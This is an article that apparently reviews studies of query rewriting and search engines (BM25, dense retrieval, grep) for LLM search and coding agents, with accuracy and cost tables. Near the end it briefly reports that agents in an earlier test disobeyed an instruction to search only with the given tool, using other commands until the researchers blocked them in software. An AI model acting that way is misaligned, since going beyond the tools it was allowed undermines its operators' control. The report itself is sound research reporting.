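The clearest tests of rewriting for BM25 ran one search per query, outside an agent's loop. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used programmers' descriptions of their code changes as queries to find the files they had edited. Many descriptions contained checklists and other template text. Removing it shortened them by about 40% and, on descriptions from 2026, raised BM25's ranking score by about 0.19 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The dense engine didn't benefit.

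Longer queries helped BM25 just as much. A language model guessed which function names, file names and error terms might occur in the code, and adding these terms to the query raised BM25's score by 0.11 to 0.19. Adding ordinary prose without such terms made almost no difference.

Even a few words can change the ranking. One description began with "DOC:" and ended with "as docs state", which made BM25 favour documentation files and rank the right file eighth. When the description was rewritten without those words, BM25 ranked the right file first.

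The effect of query length on BM25 therefore depends on which words the agent adds. This may explain why older studies reached conflicting results. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* reports that short queries have typically outperformed long ones on the same engine, whereas Pal and colleagues found that longer queries did better on average.

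Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval*, trained models to rewrite people's questions for particular engines. The table gives average ranking scores out of 100 on eleven sets of questions:

| What the prompt said during training | BM25 | Contriever (dense) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rewriting | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| General advice, without naming the engine | 53.1 | 54.5 |
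| The engine's name, with the style left to the model | 56.9 | 53.2 |
| The engine's name and the style to use | 56.2 | 56.3 |

The prescribed query style was keywords for BM25 and an imagined document for Contriever. One trained model shortened "who does dwyane wade play for right now" to `Dwyane Wade current` for BM25, and another expanded a four-word question about a song into a paragraph for Contriever.

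Naming BM25 in the prompt added 3 to 4 points, even without telling the model to use keywords. Yuan and colleagues think that models already know how BM25 works because so much of their training text discusses it. If so, naming the engine may be an easy way to improve results, although all these models were also trained to search with it.

A prompt alone did worse on Contriever, a dense search engine. Without rewriting, the engine averaged 28.8 on a different group of question sets. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the queries, the average fell to 27.4, even with instructions written for Contriever. A trained rewriter raised it to 35.0. This fits the view that training changes queries in ways that instructions may not, at least for an older model on a dense engine.

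### Extra searches and money

An agent that eventually finds the answer may still have wasted searches and tokens along the way. In three comparisons where the agent got better search results, however, accuracy changed much more than the number of calls:

| Change | Accuracy | Calls per question | Cost of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, from BM25 to dense retrieval | 55.9% → 70.1% | 23.2 → 21.7 | $400 → $361 |
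| GPT-5.4 in Pi-Serini, from default to better BM25 settings | 64% → 82% | 22.6 → 23.1 | $24.10 → $21.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b with BM25 on passages, after adding a re-ranker | 57.2% → 68.9% | 31.0 → 27.6 | Not given |

Agents that got poor results didn't search long enough to make up for them. Doug Turnbull's shopping agents also rarely searched a second time. An operator who looks only at the number of calls could therefore miss most of the harm. These comparisons changed the search engine rather than the queries, so they show how agents respond to poor results in general but don't measure how an overlong query affects accuracy.

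More time didn't help much either. When Hsu and colleagues raised Pi-Serini's time limit per question from five minutes to an hour, GPT-5.4 made four more calls on average, and its accuracy rose from 82% to 83%.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that, among six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, those that searched more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.77). Accuracy was associated with clean queries and useful results. Weak agents may search more because they are struggling, so the correlation doesn't show that searching more lowers accuracy. But some repeat searches add almost nothing. Pezzuti and colleagues found that agents tended to alternate between substantially changing a query and resending an old one.

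### Code search with a fixed model

Xue and colleagues also tested complete coding agents. They ran one model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 96 programming tasks with four ways to search. They counted a task as a success only if the agent edited exactly the files that the real programmer had edited.

| Search tool | Tasks with exactly the right files |
| --- | --- |
| Command line, including grep | 13.5% |
| BM25 | 16.7% |
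| Dense retrieval | 14.6% |
| A program that chose BM25 or dense retrieval for each task | 17.7% |

The best and worst tools differed by four tasks, which could easily be chance. Changing the model had a larger effect. On 30 of the tasks, success ranged from 3% for Gemma 4 31B to 30% for Kimi K3. Agents that found few of the right files had often chosen a wrong file early and kept editing it.

The choice between dense retrieval and BM25 can matter for a particular query even if it hardly changes the average score. By a looser measure, which requires only one correct file, dense retrieval did much better when the task description had few rare words, and BM25 did better when it had many.

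In an earlier version of the test, agents also disobeyed a prompt instruction to search only with the tool provided, using other commands in most runs. Xue and colleagues then blocked those commands in software.

### Why strict matching is different

The command line is the only tool in these comparisons that offers strict matching. Grep finds lines that contain a given string or pattern, and agents that had it did about as well as the others. But exact search suits code unusually well, because a programmer who calls a function has to write its exact name, whereas whoever wrote the bridge memo was free to write "crossing". An agent at the command line can also list the files and guess from their names where to look, so it doesn't depend entirely on text search.

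BM25 could rank a page near the top even if it contained only eight of the thirteen words in GPT-5.5's query, whereas an AND engine would exclude it. Under the earlier assumptions, a thirteen-word query on an AND engine finds a given relevant page only 1% of the time. Even 23 different queries of that length, about as many as GPT-5 made per question, would together find it only about 20% of the time if their chances were independent. A single three-word query would find it more often. Repeated searching is therefore a poor remedy on an AND engine unless the agent also drops or replaces words.

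Better ranking doesn't solve this problem either. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* tested six dense rankers in its Boolean system, and accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus ranged only from 34.6% to 38.0%. That 3.4-point range is smaller than the 6.4 points the system lost without its fallback.
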